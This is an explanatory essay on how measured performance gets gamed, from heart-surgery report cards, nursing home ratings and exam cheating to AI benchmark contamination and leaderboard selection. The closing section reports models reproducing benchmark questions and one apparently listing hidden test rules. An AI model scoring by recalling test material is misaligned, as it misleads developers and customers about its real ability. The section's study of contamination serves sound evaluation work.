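Surgeons might improve to win patients or because they dislike doing worse than their colleagues. Kolstad (2013) separated these motives using Pennsylvania's report cards. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with other surgeons as to the financial incentive to attract patients.

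But private feedback may not be enough. Chen and Meinecke (2012) studied a period when Pennsylvania gave report cards to hospitals and surgeons but did not publish them. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, they found no sign that surgeons were selecting patients, but death rates fell by only 0.05 percentage points. Surgeons may care more about a poor ranking when others can see it.

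### Angioplasty in states that publish results

New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts have also published death rates after angioplasty. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, by the cardiologist Jeffrey Zimmet, puts the risk of death at around 0.6% for planned procedures, nearly 5% for the type of heart attack that most urgently needs angioplasty, and over 40% for patients in cardiogenic shock. On those figures, one patient in shock adds as many expected deaths to a doctor's record as 67 patients having planned procedures. Risk adjustment should allow for this, but a doctor who doesn't trust the adjustment has good reason to avoid patients in shock.

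In *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012) compared Medicare heart attack patients in those three states with patients in seven nearby states that did not publish results. The table gives the share who had an angioplasty in 2010.

| Heart attack patients | States that publish | Other states |
|---|---|---|
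| All | 37.7% | 42.7% |
| Most urgent type of heart attack | 61.8% | 68.0% |
| Cardiogenic shock or cardiac arrest | 41.5% | 46.7% |

These differences might have existed before publication began. Massachusetts offers a better test, because it began publishing in 2005 and the data go back to 2002. Its angioplasty rate rose from 40.6% to 41.1%, while the rate in the other states rose from 41.8% to 45.6%. The difference-in-differences estimate is −3.3 percentage points (0.5 − 3.8), which reflects a smaller increase in Massachusetts rather than an overall decrease.

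Among patients with shock or cardiac arrest, the same calculation gives a relative fall of 8.5 points. That figure is less convincing because Massachusetts started well ahead, at 44.2% against 36.6% in the other states, which may have been catching up.

Patients were no more likely to die in the states that published results. KFF Health News' *Revealing Angioplasty Outcomes Didn't Improve Patient Mortality* reports that Joynt and colleagues offered two explanations for the lower number of angioplasties in those states. Doctors may have stopped doing futile or unnecessary ones, or they may have avoided patients who would have benefited. We can't tell which from the death rates. If five patients in every hundred went without an angioplasty that would have cut their risk of death by five percentage points, that would add only 0.25 deaths per hundred heart attacks, which a study of this size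 could easily miss.

Doctors' accounts support the second explanation. In a survey of cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts, 65% said they had avoided an angioplasty at least twice because a bad outcome might hurt their published results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *65% of Massachusetts, New York cardiologists avoid PCIs*. Fifty-nine percent said colleagues had sometimes or often pressed them to avoid a procedure because the patient might die. More experienced cardiologists were less likely to report avoiding patients. We can't tell from the survey how many of the avoided procedures would have helped.

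### Taking the sickest patients out of the figures

New York stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock in its ratings, as a trial in 2006 and permanently in 2008. If fear for their ratings had kept doctors from treating these patients, angioplasty should then have become more common among them. It did, but it also became more common in Michigan, which did not publish results. Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, matched similar patients in the two states.

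| Shock patients who had angioplasty | 2002–05 | 2006–07 | From 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

New York's rate rose by 9.6 percentage points and Michigan's by 16.6, so New York fell further behind. This comparison gives no sign that the exclusion helped. The results were similar when the researchers used New Jersey or California instead of Michigan.

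McCabe and colleagues (2016) reached a more favorable conclusion from statewide hospital records. According to Zimmet, they found that New York doctors became 28% more likely to perform an angioplasty on a patient in shock, compared with only 9% for doctors in four other states. The two studies' results are similar for New York but differ for other states. Massachusetts, one of McCabe's four comparison states, began publishing its own results during the study. If that discouraged doctors there from performing the procedure, it would have held down the comparison group's average and made New York look better.

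McCabe and colleagues also found that the share of New York's shock patients who died in the hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. Cardiovascular Business, a trade publication, quotes them as saying that this fall was significantly greater than in the comparison states. The extra angioplasties can't explain the whole fall of 11.6 percentage points. The share of patients who had one rose by 9.2 points, so deaths would have fallen by only 9.2 points even if every additional procedure had saved a life. Hospitals may have improved other parts of care, or doctors may have begun to classify less severely ill patients as being in shock.

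Doctors had a reason to do that, since patients who met the state's strict definition of shock no longer affected their ratings. Doctors could show that a patient met it with a right heart catheterization, a test that measures pressures in the heart through a thin tube. Bangalore and colleagues found that after the exclusion began, this test became less common among heart attack patients in general but significantly more common among those in shock. The increase suggests that doctors ordered the test for the sake of their ratings, but it doesn't prove it, because the test also has medical uses.

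In 2010 New York also excluded some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest, but this seems to have had no effect on treatment. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, studied 26,379 heart attack patients with cardiac arrest in New York and several other states. Patients in New York were 21% less likely than those in the other states to have an angioplasty before the change and 18% less likely afterward, and the narrowing of the gap could easily be due to chance. The exclusion covered only selected patients, and a doctor in an emergency might not know whether a patient would qualify.

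The Society of Thoracic Surgeons has a database that covers about 95% of American heart surgery programs. According to Leivaditis and colleagues, the society gives star ratings to hospitals and surgical programs instead of individual surgeons, and it counts major complications as well as deaths.

### Nursing home care that the reports left out

Heart surgery reports gave doctors a reason to choose their patients. Nursing homes could respond differently, by moving staff time from care the public couldn't see to care it could. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of an agent with several tasks predicts this shift.

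In 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing quality measures for nursing homes, such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. It started in six states in April and expanded nationwide in November. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores improved on the published measures but got worse on aspects of care that the agency did not publish in this form. Lu found no evidence that nursing homes cut their spending on care, so they seem to have redirected effort instead of reducing it.

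Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, gives an idea of the size of the change. It covers 5,434 nursing homes that had their annual inspection between January and September 2002. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Lu compared homes inspected before April with homes inspected after it, both in the six pilot states and elsewhere.

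The reports reduced the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems, one of the published measures, by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6%. The share of residents confined to bed also clearly fell. Three other published measures did not change significantly. One of them, needing help with daily activities, may be very hard to improve, since good nursing can't restore movement to someone who has permanently lost it.

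Meanwhile, citations rose by about 1.2 per inspection. The increase was in citations for problems with residents' quality of life and the running of the home, neither of which the new measures covered. Unpublished aspects of medical and nursing care did not get worse, perhaps because they depend on much of the same work as the published ones. Nonprofit homes responded in the same way as for-profit ones, although one might expect them to have less reason to neglect what customers can't see.

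The rise in citations doesn't prove that residents were worse off overall. Lu points out that moving effort toward the published measures could help residents if those measures matter most to their health. Inspectors in the pilot states may also have become stricter once nursing homes there got more attention, which would raise citations without any change in care. The results cover only the first few months.

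*Does information matter?* used the same gradual introduction of the reports over a longer period, from 1999 to 2005, and found that they generally had no relationship to the quality of care or to which homes people chose. But homes that faced more competition improved more than others. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* lists several earlier studies that found improvements after the reports began, including less pain and less use of physical restraints. It attributes these improvements mainly to steps the homes took to improve care.

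### Staffing figures that homes supplied themselves

Medicare later combined its information on nursing homes into a rating of one to five stars, based on inspections, staffing and quality measures. Independent inspectors supplied the inspection results, but the homes reported their own staffing and quality measures (Brookings, 2016). A home's rating began with its inspection result and could then move up or down according to the figures it reported. A home with three stars from the inspectors could reach five by reporting both excellent staffing and quality measures.

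Brookings cites research which found that one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the star ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than 6%. A home that exaggerated its staffing could therefore attract more residents without paying for more nurses.

Researchers looked for exaggeration by comparing what homes reported with records that were harder to falsify. More nurses cost more, so reported staffing and spending should rise together. *The Relationship Between Reported Staffing and Expenditures in Nursing Homes* found that this link weakened for licensed practical nurses after the star ratings began.

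In *Under pressure*, Ody-Brasier and Sharkey (2019) studied how nursing homes responded when the number of nursing hours required for each star changed. Homes at risk of losing a star tended to report more staff afterward, but their residents did not have fewer bedsores, which good staffing should help prevent. The researchers considered false reporting a strong possibility, though they had no direct evidence of it. They found little support for two other explanations, that the homes had hired too few nurses to make a difference or had used the new ones badly.

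Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, studied the 2009 to 2013 ratings of 1,219 California nursing homes, along with the homes' financial records and patient complaints. According to UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*, they concluded that at least 6% of homes inflated their reports, and that larger and for-profit homes were the most likely to do so. If the true figure is close to 6%, most homes reported honestly. But inflated ratings are most likely to mislead people choosing between highly rated homes, because dishonest homes will tend to have high ratings.

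In 2018 Medicare began to base the staffing part of the rating on payroll records, which show the hours a home paid for each day. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) found that these records showed lower staffing than the homes' own reports had. Staffing dropped sharply on weekends, and it rose around the time of the annual inspection before falling again. Inspectors may therefore see a home at its best. Payroll records make it harder for a home to overstate its staffing, but it can still schedule more nurses when it expects an inspection.

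Nursing homes still supply most of the data for the quality measures. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* notes that two recent national studies found substantial underreporting of at least some of the problems homes must record. So the switch to payroll data corrected the staffing part of the rating but left much of the quality-measure part open to the same kind of manipulation.

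### Penalties for patients who return to the hospital

Since October 2012, Medicare has reduced payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted within 30 days more often than expected. The program began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) found that the readmission rate for these conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015.

A hospital can keep a returning patient in a bed for "observation" without admitting her, and the visit doesn't count as a readmission. The share of patients who returned for observation rose from 2.6% to 4.7% over the same years, so relabeling could account for up to 2.1 points of the 3.7-point fall in readmissions. But observation didn't increase most at the hospitals that reduced readmissions most, and it also became more common for conditions that carried no penalty.

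A change in paperwork is a more serious problem for the program's reputation. Around the time Congress created the penalty, Medicare's electronic claims began letting hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. This made patients look sicker and raised their expected readmission rate, so the risk-adjusted rate could fall without any gaming, even if just as many patients came back. Ody and colleagues (2019) estimated that this change accounted for about half of the apparent fall in risk-adjusted readmissions.

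Gupta (2021) compared hospitals that had more to lose from the penalty with those that had less. He found that the penalty reduced readmissions, and attributed about half of the reduction to better care and the rest to hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

Refusing to readmit patients could be dangerous, and researchers disagree about whether it increased deaths. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) found that after the program began, deaths within 30 days of leaving the hospital rose among heart failure and pneumonia patients, but not heart attack patients. But deaths after heart failure had already been rising, and Gupta's comparison between hospitals, which accounts better for national trends, suggests that the penalty reduced deaths.

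### Waiting times in England

In the early 2000s the British government set strict limits on waiting times in England's public hospitals and threatened to dismiss managers who exceeded them. Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours.

Bevan and Hood (2006) described how hospitals and ambulance services gamed such targets. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when the patient came in. Some brought in extra staff while the government was measuring their performance. Ambulance crews were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some services altered their records to make slower responses appear to meet the limit.

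Waits for planned operations nevertheless became shorter. Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not put the same pressure on managers. Long waits fell more in England. The researchers found no sign that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely monitored work, or that patients were in worse health when they left.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied the four-hour limit using the method that exposed score changes by New York's teachers. Far more patients than expected left the emergency department just before four hours, and fewer than expected left just after. On an exam, that pattern shows that somebody changed the scores, but in a hospital it can also mean that staff hurried and patients really waited less. The researchers estimated that the target shortened waits for the affected patients and reduced deaths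 among them.

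## What has been shown to reduce gaming?

Each remedy works against some kinds of gaming but not others, and the evidence is strongest for those that prevent people from altering scores. New York ended the alteration of Regents scores by having teachers from other schools grade the exams. That kind of remedy would not stop a teacher from drilling her class on predictable questions, or a surgeon from turning away a sick patient.

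### Making scores harder to alter

Cameras in Romanian exam rooms also made exam scores harder to falsify, and payroll records did the same for staffing figures at American nursing homes. Indonesia made scores harder to falsify on a much larger scale when it moved its national exams onto computers.

Indonesia's ninth-grade final exam determined most places in senior secondary schools, and district governments treated good results as a matter of prestige. *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) describes teachers who handed out answer keys or corrected students' answer sheets before sending them away. The education ministry already graded the papers centrally, and teachers from other schools supervised the exam, but these precautions were not enough because answer keys circulated beforehand and the answer sheets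 still passed through the school.

The ministry first tried printing more versions of the exam, going from two per room to 20 by 2013. In 2015 it began calculating an "integrity index" for each school from suspicious patterns in the answers, much as Jacob and Levitt had done in Chicago. A third of schools fell below the ministry's threshold for sufficient evidence of cheating. The ministry told the district governments the results but punished nobody, and most schools' index scores hardly changed the next year.

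The computer exam, which also began in 2015, removed the opportunity to cheat. A server drew each pupil's questions from a bank of 30,000 per subject, so an answer key was useless and neighbors had nothing to copy. The computer graded the answers and sent them straight to the ministry. By 2019, 78% of junior secondary schools were using it.

Berkhout and colleagues compared schools that switched to computers between 2017 and 2019 with schools still using paper in 2019. In the first year, switching lowered a school's average by 6.3 points out of 100, or half a standard deviation. Some pupils may have done worse because they weren't used to computers, so the researchers looked separately at schools that already had a computer lab. Among those that switched in 2019, scores fell by 6.8 points in schools the index had flagged and by 2.1 points in the rest. Overall, the researchers estimate that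 cheating explains about four times as much of the drop as lack of computers does.

The new scores also changed which places appeared to need help. The richest fifth of districts had outscored the poorest fifth by 0.5 points on paper, but did so by 6.2 points on computers. In districts where every school had switched by 2019, a district's rank in 2015 did not predict its rank in 2019 (the correlation was −0.1), although schools within a district kept much the same order. The paper exam had therefore been much more misleading for officials comparing districts than for parents comparing local schools.

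*From Cheating to Learning* found no recovery in scores within three years of schools switching to computer exams, which would have suggested that pupils studied harder once they could no longer cheat. An earlier draft reported a recovery within two years, but the published version corrects for a change in the schools still using paper. As more schools in a district switched, those schools cheated less too, perhaps because answer keys became scarcer or supervisors stricter. If computer schools stay at 50 points while paper schools slip from 57 to 55, the gap narrows by two points even though nobody has learned more. The study could not follow schools for longer than three years because the government abolished the exams in 2020.

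Giving the exams on computers cut their yearly running cost from about $9.2 million to $2.4 million, not counting the initial spending on computers, internet connections and servers.

*Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh, 2020) compared official test scores in India with results from independent tests. It found that paper tests supervised by teachers in the state of Andhra Pradesh severely exaggerated achievement in both private and government schools, even without strong incentives to cheat. In an experiment covering more than 2,400 schools, scores from tests on tablets closely matched the independent results. According to the Stockholm School of Economics, where Singh works, the tablets showed one question at a time and prevented teachers from changing answers, and an outside invigilator was present. Because these changes were made together, the tablets may not explain all of the improvement.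 In southern Italy, outside monitors reduced manipulation of paper tests without any new technology.

Paper tests can also produce more accurate scores without monitors in every room. *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh and Berg, 2024) studied the state of Madhya Pradesh, which tests more than six million pupils a year. When the same pupils answered the same questions in an independent test, their achievement was half what the official data showed. Within the same school, the exaggeration was smaller in grades that used several versions of the test and outside graders. But pupils in those grades also differ in age from the others, which may explain part of the difference.

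### Questions that reveal coaching

A secure exam can still be predictable. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes mixing unfamiliar *audit questions* into the official test and comparing pupils' results on these with their results on the usual questions. This avoids the problems of a separate audit test such as NAEP, which covers only a few grades, reports on a different scale and may not get pupils' full effort.

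Their proposal starts from the difference between what a test rewards and what people take its score to mean. If πᵢ is how well pupils perform on a particular skill or style of question, and ζ is the test score, then the weight of that skill or style in the test is

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

or how much the score rises when pupils get slightly better at it. Each skill also has a weight in the conclusion people want to draw, such as "these pupils know algebra". Inflation becomes possible when the two sets of weights differ. If probability is a tenth of the curriculum but never appears on the test, its λ is zero, and a teacher can raise scores by dropping it in favor of topics that do appear.

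Koretz and Béguin call this *reallocation*, and they use *coaching* only for teaching details of the test that have no importance of their own. One test-preparation book in Massachusetts advised pupils to learn the "popular Pythagorean ratios", 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions about right triangles usually have whole-number answers. A pupil who has memorized them can find the missing side of a typical exam triangle without understanding the theorem. An audit question could give the two short sides as 2 and 3, which makes the long side √13. Other audit questions would cover topics the test normally leaves out.

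This invented example shows how to read the results.

| Share of answers correct | First year | Third year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual questions | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Audit questions | 50% | 54% | 4 points |

The audit questions were harder from the start, so the comparison uses gains in scores. About 11 of the 15 points gained did not carry over to unfamiliar questions, which suggests score inflation.

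The calculation requires audit questions in the first year, before anyone knows which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn to recognize those questions by the third. Test designers who add audit questions later can target the tricks taught in preparation books, but they have no first-year audit scores for comparison. Without those, they can't tell whether pupils do worse on the audit questions because of coaching or because those questions are harder. They can still compare schools. If pupils at one school score 20 points lower on the audit questions than on the usual ones, and pupils at another score only 5 points lower, the first school probably coached more.

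The first three trials of this method used mathematics tests from three grades in New York. The gap between scores on the usual questions and on the audit questions tended to be wider among pupils who had just missed the "proficient" level the year before and in schools with more poverty, where earlier research had found more test preparation and inflation. Other comparisons found no such pattern, although features of the trials made inflation hard to detect. The method can therefore reveal inflation, but not yet reliably. The trials did not test whether teachers coach less when they expect unfamiliar questions.

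Trying out a test before anything depends on it cannot replace such checks. A chapter on accountability in the testing handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) endorses earlier work showing that evidence of a test's validity when stakes are low is not enough to justify using it for accountability.

### Paying teachers by their pupils' ranks

A pass mark encourages teachers to concentrate on pupils just below it. Barlevy and Neal (2012) designed a bonus without a pass mark, called *pay for percentile*. It compares each pupil with pupils at other schools who started the year at a similar level. The pupil's percentile is the share of those pupils she outscores at the end of the year, and the teacher's bonus depends on the average percentile of the class.

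In the earlier example, ten hours of tutoring would add 20 points to Ana's score or 10 to Ben's or Carla's, but a pass rate rewarded only tutoring Ben. Suppose every two points move a pupil past 3% of her rivals. Ten hours of tutoring would then raise Ana's percentile by 30, or Ben's or Carla's by 15. The teacher earns most by tutoring Ana, who also learns most. Barlevy and Neal prove that, under certain conditions, the scheme leads teachers to give every pupil the right amount of effort.

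The bonus depends only on how pupils rank, so the authorities can write a completely new test each year without converting its scores to an old scale. Teachers then gain less from studying past papers. But ranks can't show whether pupils in general are learning more, since the average percentile is always about 50. Barlevy and Neal would measure that with a separate test that doesn't affect teachers' pay. Their scheme doesn't stop teachers from altering answers, so it still needs a secure exam.

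*Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (Gilligan and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Uganda that tested whether pay for percentile would also discourage schools from getting rid of weak pupils. Some schools there encourage such pupils to drop out before the final primary exam, because poor results draw unwelcome attention. Offering the scheme to sixth-grade teachers did not raise mathematics scores overall, but it increased the share of pupils still attending a year later from 56% to 60%. The benefits were concentrated in schools that had mathematics textbooks, where scores rose too. A bonus probably can't achieve much when teachers lack basic materials.

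Trials comparing the scheme with simpler bonuses have had mixed results. In 216 schools in western China, Loyalka and colleagues (2019) found that it raised achievement more than bonuses for a class's average score or average gain, and that both stronger and weaker pupils improved. In Tanzania, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023) compared it with a bonus for each pupil who reached any of several fixed levels. Both raised scores, and the simpler bonus worked at least as well. Because it has several levels, the simpler bonus also gives teachers some reason to help pupils of different abilities, and they can work out in advance what they will earn.

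### Counting everyone who has the illness

When a state reports deaths among all patients admitted with a heart attack, not just those who had surgery, a surgeon can't remove a patient from the figures by refusing to operate. A hospital also gets credit for avoiding an operation that would do the patient more harm than good.

The early reports of this kind in California and Wisconsin caused no detectable selection, though perhaps because few doctors paid attention to them. Published death rates can also mislead if they count only deaths in the hospital. A program in and around Cleveland, Ohio, published such rates for several illnesses from the early 1990s. *Mortality Trends During a Program That Publicly Reported Hospital Performance* (Baker, Einstadter and colleagues, 2002) followed Medicare patients with six conditions from 1991 to 1997. After adjusting for risk, deaths in the hospital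 fell significantly for four of the conditions. But deaths soon after leaving rose for most conditions, so the death rate within 30 days of admission fell significantly only for heart failure and chronic lung disease, and it rose for stroke.

Hospitals across the country were shortening stays in those years, so this does not prove gaming. Still, a report that counts deaths over a fixed period avoids the problem, and Medicare later used a 30-day period for the death rates it published for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Joynt, Orav and colleagues (2016) found that deaths from these illnesses fell no faster after publication than before, so reducing the room for gaming does not by itself improve care.

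Hospitals can also change which illness they record. Lindenauer and colleagues (2012) found that between 2003 and 2009, American hospitals recorded pneumonia as the main diagnosis for fewer patients. They recorded many more with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as the main diagnosis and pneumonia as the second. The death rate among patients whose main diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 5.8% to 4.2%, but the rate among all the pneumonia patients combined changed little. Concern about ratings could explain the relabeling, but so could payment rules and changing medical practice.

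Reporting by illness also makes it harder to judge surgeons, because most heart attack patients never have a bypass.

### Lower stakes or several measures

Lowering the stakes reduces the reward for every kind of gaming. Berkhout and colleagues cite research from Mexico in which the share of high-school exams with suspicious answers rose from 7% to 32% after two years of cash rewards for pupils and teachers. But lower stakes may also weaken the incentive to teach well.

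In 2001 Wales stopped publishing tables of schools' exam results, while England continued. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013), in *A Natural Experiment in School Accountability*, found that Welsh pupils then made markedly less progress than similar pupils in England, except at schools that had been near the top of the tables. Some of England's advantage may be score inflation, since the study measured progress with the same exams that the tables reported. But outside examiners graded those exams, so teachers could not simply have raised the marks.

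How far to lower the stakes depends on how easy gaming is. In the earlier model, an agent divides effort between teaching, t, and gaming, g. The two were equally hard, and the best strength of stakes, b, was 1/2. Suppose that better security makes gaming k times as hard, so that the total burden on the agent is (t² + kg²)/2. The agent now chooses t = b and g = b/k, and the surplus is b − b²/2 − b²/(2k), which is greatest at b = k/(k + 1).

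| Cost of gaming (k) | Best stakes (b) | Real teaching | Gaming | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

Weak stakes are the best an employer can do when gaming is easy, but when gaming is hard, stronger stakes produce more teaching and less gaming. This is a reason to make a measure hard to game before deciding how much should depend on it.

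Officials can also lower the stakes for some people without lowering them for everyone. A framework described by the National Academy of Education separates high-stakes from low-stakes uses of tests, and uses for individuals from uses for groups. New York's plan to stop requiring Regents exams for graduation would lower the stakes for pupils while leaving schools accountable for test results.

Critics of weaker accountability worry that it would reduce both effort and information. A report from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, warns that American education without results-based accountability and good tests would "fly blind". The concern about effort is stronger, because a low-stakes test such as NAEP still provides information, though not about individual schools.

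Using several measures can keep the overall stakes the same while making each measure matter less. The National Education Policy Center's *Educational Accountability 3.0* (2023) recommends a broader range of indicators of school quality, and Koretz and Béguin suggest giving substantial weight to inspectors' judgments or dropout rates. Hennessy and Goodhart's result that distortion grows with the square of a measure's weight supports this, because splitting the same total weight equally between two measures halves the distortion. But this assumes that people must manipulate each measure separately. If the same drill raises scores on two tests, adding the second test does little to reduce gaming.

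Adding a measure can even make gaming easier if the new measure is less secure than the existing one, as nursing homes' own staffing reports were. *The Limits of Accounting-Based Accountability in Education (and Far Beyond)* (2019) argues more broadly that improving what officials can count and verify will only very rarely solve a problem of accountability. The Indonesian results partly support this, since honest scores did not lead to higher ones within three years. But the honest scores did show the government which districts were behind, which the old exam had hidden.

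## Do benchmark scores overstate what AI systems can do?

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives two well-known examples. MMLU has thousands of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval has short programming problems that a computer marks by running the model's code.

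Few customers can try every system on their own work, so these scores matter a lot to developers. According to Microsoft (2026), high scores attract users, which pressures developers to improve on whichever benchmarks the industry watches. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by a single leaderboard.

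Some published scores overstate ability, in a few cases by more than ten percentage points. But AI systems have made large gains on tasks where memorized answers would help little or not at all.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmark questions are available. *Contamination* means that test questions, or close copies of them, have entered a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, like a pupil who saw the exam paper the night before. Developers may collect the questions by accident, either from a benchmark's own files or from blog posts and teaching materials that discuss them. Some add the questions on purpose. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, so an inflated score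 does not prove cheating.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by training the same small model in three ways and testing it on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 ordinary examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 ordinary examples, plus three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million ordinary examples | 61.2% |

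Training on the test questions raised the average score by about 11 points, but a much larger amount of training without them raised it by 19. Contamination also doesn't guarantee a right answer. On one mathematics competition in the set, the contaminated model still scored only 40%, although its training data had included every question three times.

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so researchers look for signs that the model has memorized the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a check for a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, in which a model must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI used another AI model to prompt three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the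 problem description word for word.

The same study found errors that made scores too low. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that was not in the task description. Such flaws would make it hard for a model that had never seen the benchmark to score much above 84%. A model that remembered the original fix could pass the flawed tasks. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and advises other developers to do the same.

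Some models released since then show much heavier contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four *base models*, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then produced the next four HumanEval problems in order, with their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Across many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

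The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's model fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjusted scores may understate a model's true ability, because it might have solved some of those questions unaided, or overstate it, because it might also have memorized questions that it didn't write out. But they show that contamination can change which model appears to be best.

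### Old questions and new ones

Researchers can compare a model's score on familiar questions with its score on new questions of the same kind, as audit tests do in schools. An early example is GSM1k, a set of new questions written to resemble those in the GSM8K benchmark. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), the largest drop was 8 percentage points, for a small model that scored 43.7% on the old questions and 35.7% on the new ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. These models are now outdated, but researchers still use the method.

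*CoEval* (2026) shows how misleading a benchmark can be when a model has trained on its questions. The researchers trained a tiny model to memorize 200 public science questions and compared it with a much more capable one, GPT-4o mini. The tiny model scored 100% on the memorized questions, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. The case was deliberately extreme, since few developers would train a model only on the test.

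The newest comparison tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It starts with DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects the tasks were based on, which makes contamination less likely. A newer benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code in 89 of these tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran two recent Chinese models on both versions.

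| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The drops could mean that developers tuned their models to tasks like the originals, which would be closer to coaching than to leaking the answers. But the altered tasks may just be harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need scores from programmers, or from a model that had no chance to prepare for the originals. Even if the whole drop reflects inflated scores, both models kept about four-fifths of their original scores.

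More specific evidence suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen hidden test material from another coding benchmark. One task requires four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify the range of notes each voice may use. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. It listed at least one apparent hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, while the previous version did so on 6. Some of these could be good guesses, since textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, and a more capable model may guess better.

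Benchmark makers can limit contamination by adding new questions regularly, as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that inflated scores need not change the order of a leaderboard. If every model gains five points from leaked questions, customers will overestimate all of them but can still pick the best.

### Testing many models and publishing one

Schools can raise their results by choosing which pupils to test. AI developers can do something similar by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

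Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no fixed questions to leak. Visitors type in whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were testing many versions privately. Shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta was testing 27 on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for questions about images. Google was testing ten. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

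This can raise a published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each has a true score of 1,200, and luck in the voting typically moves a measured score by 10 points either way (a standard deviation of 10). The top score among two versions will average about 1,206, among ten about 1,215 and among 27 about 1,220.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits that noise.

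Arena's reply is stronger on the size of the effect. By its own analysis, a developer who tests 50 versions gains only about 11 points once there are 3,000 votes, and the gain fades as new votes come in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests a larger gain, but its figures come from a simulation and are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. The gain depends on the spread of scores in the simulation, which Arena says the researchers chose arbitrarily. In the example above, halving the typical error to 5 points would cut the advantage of testing 27 versions from 20 points to 10.

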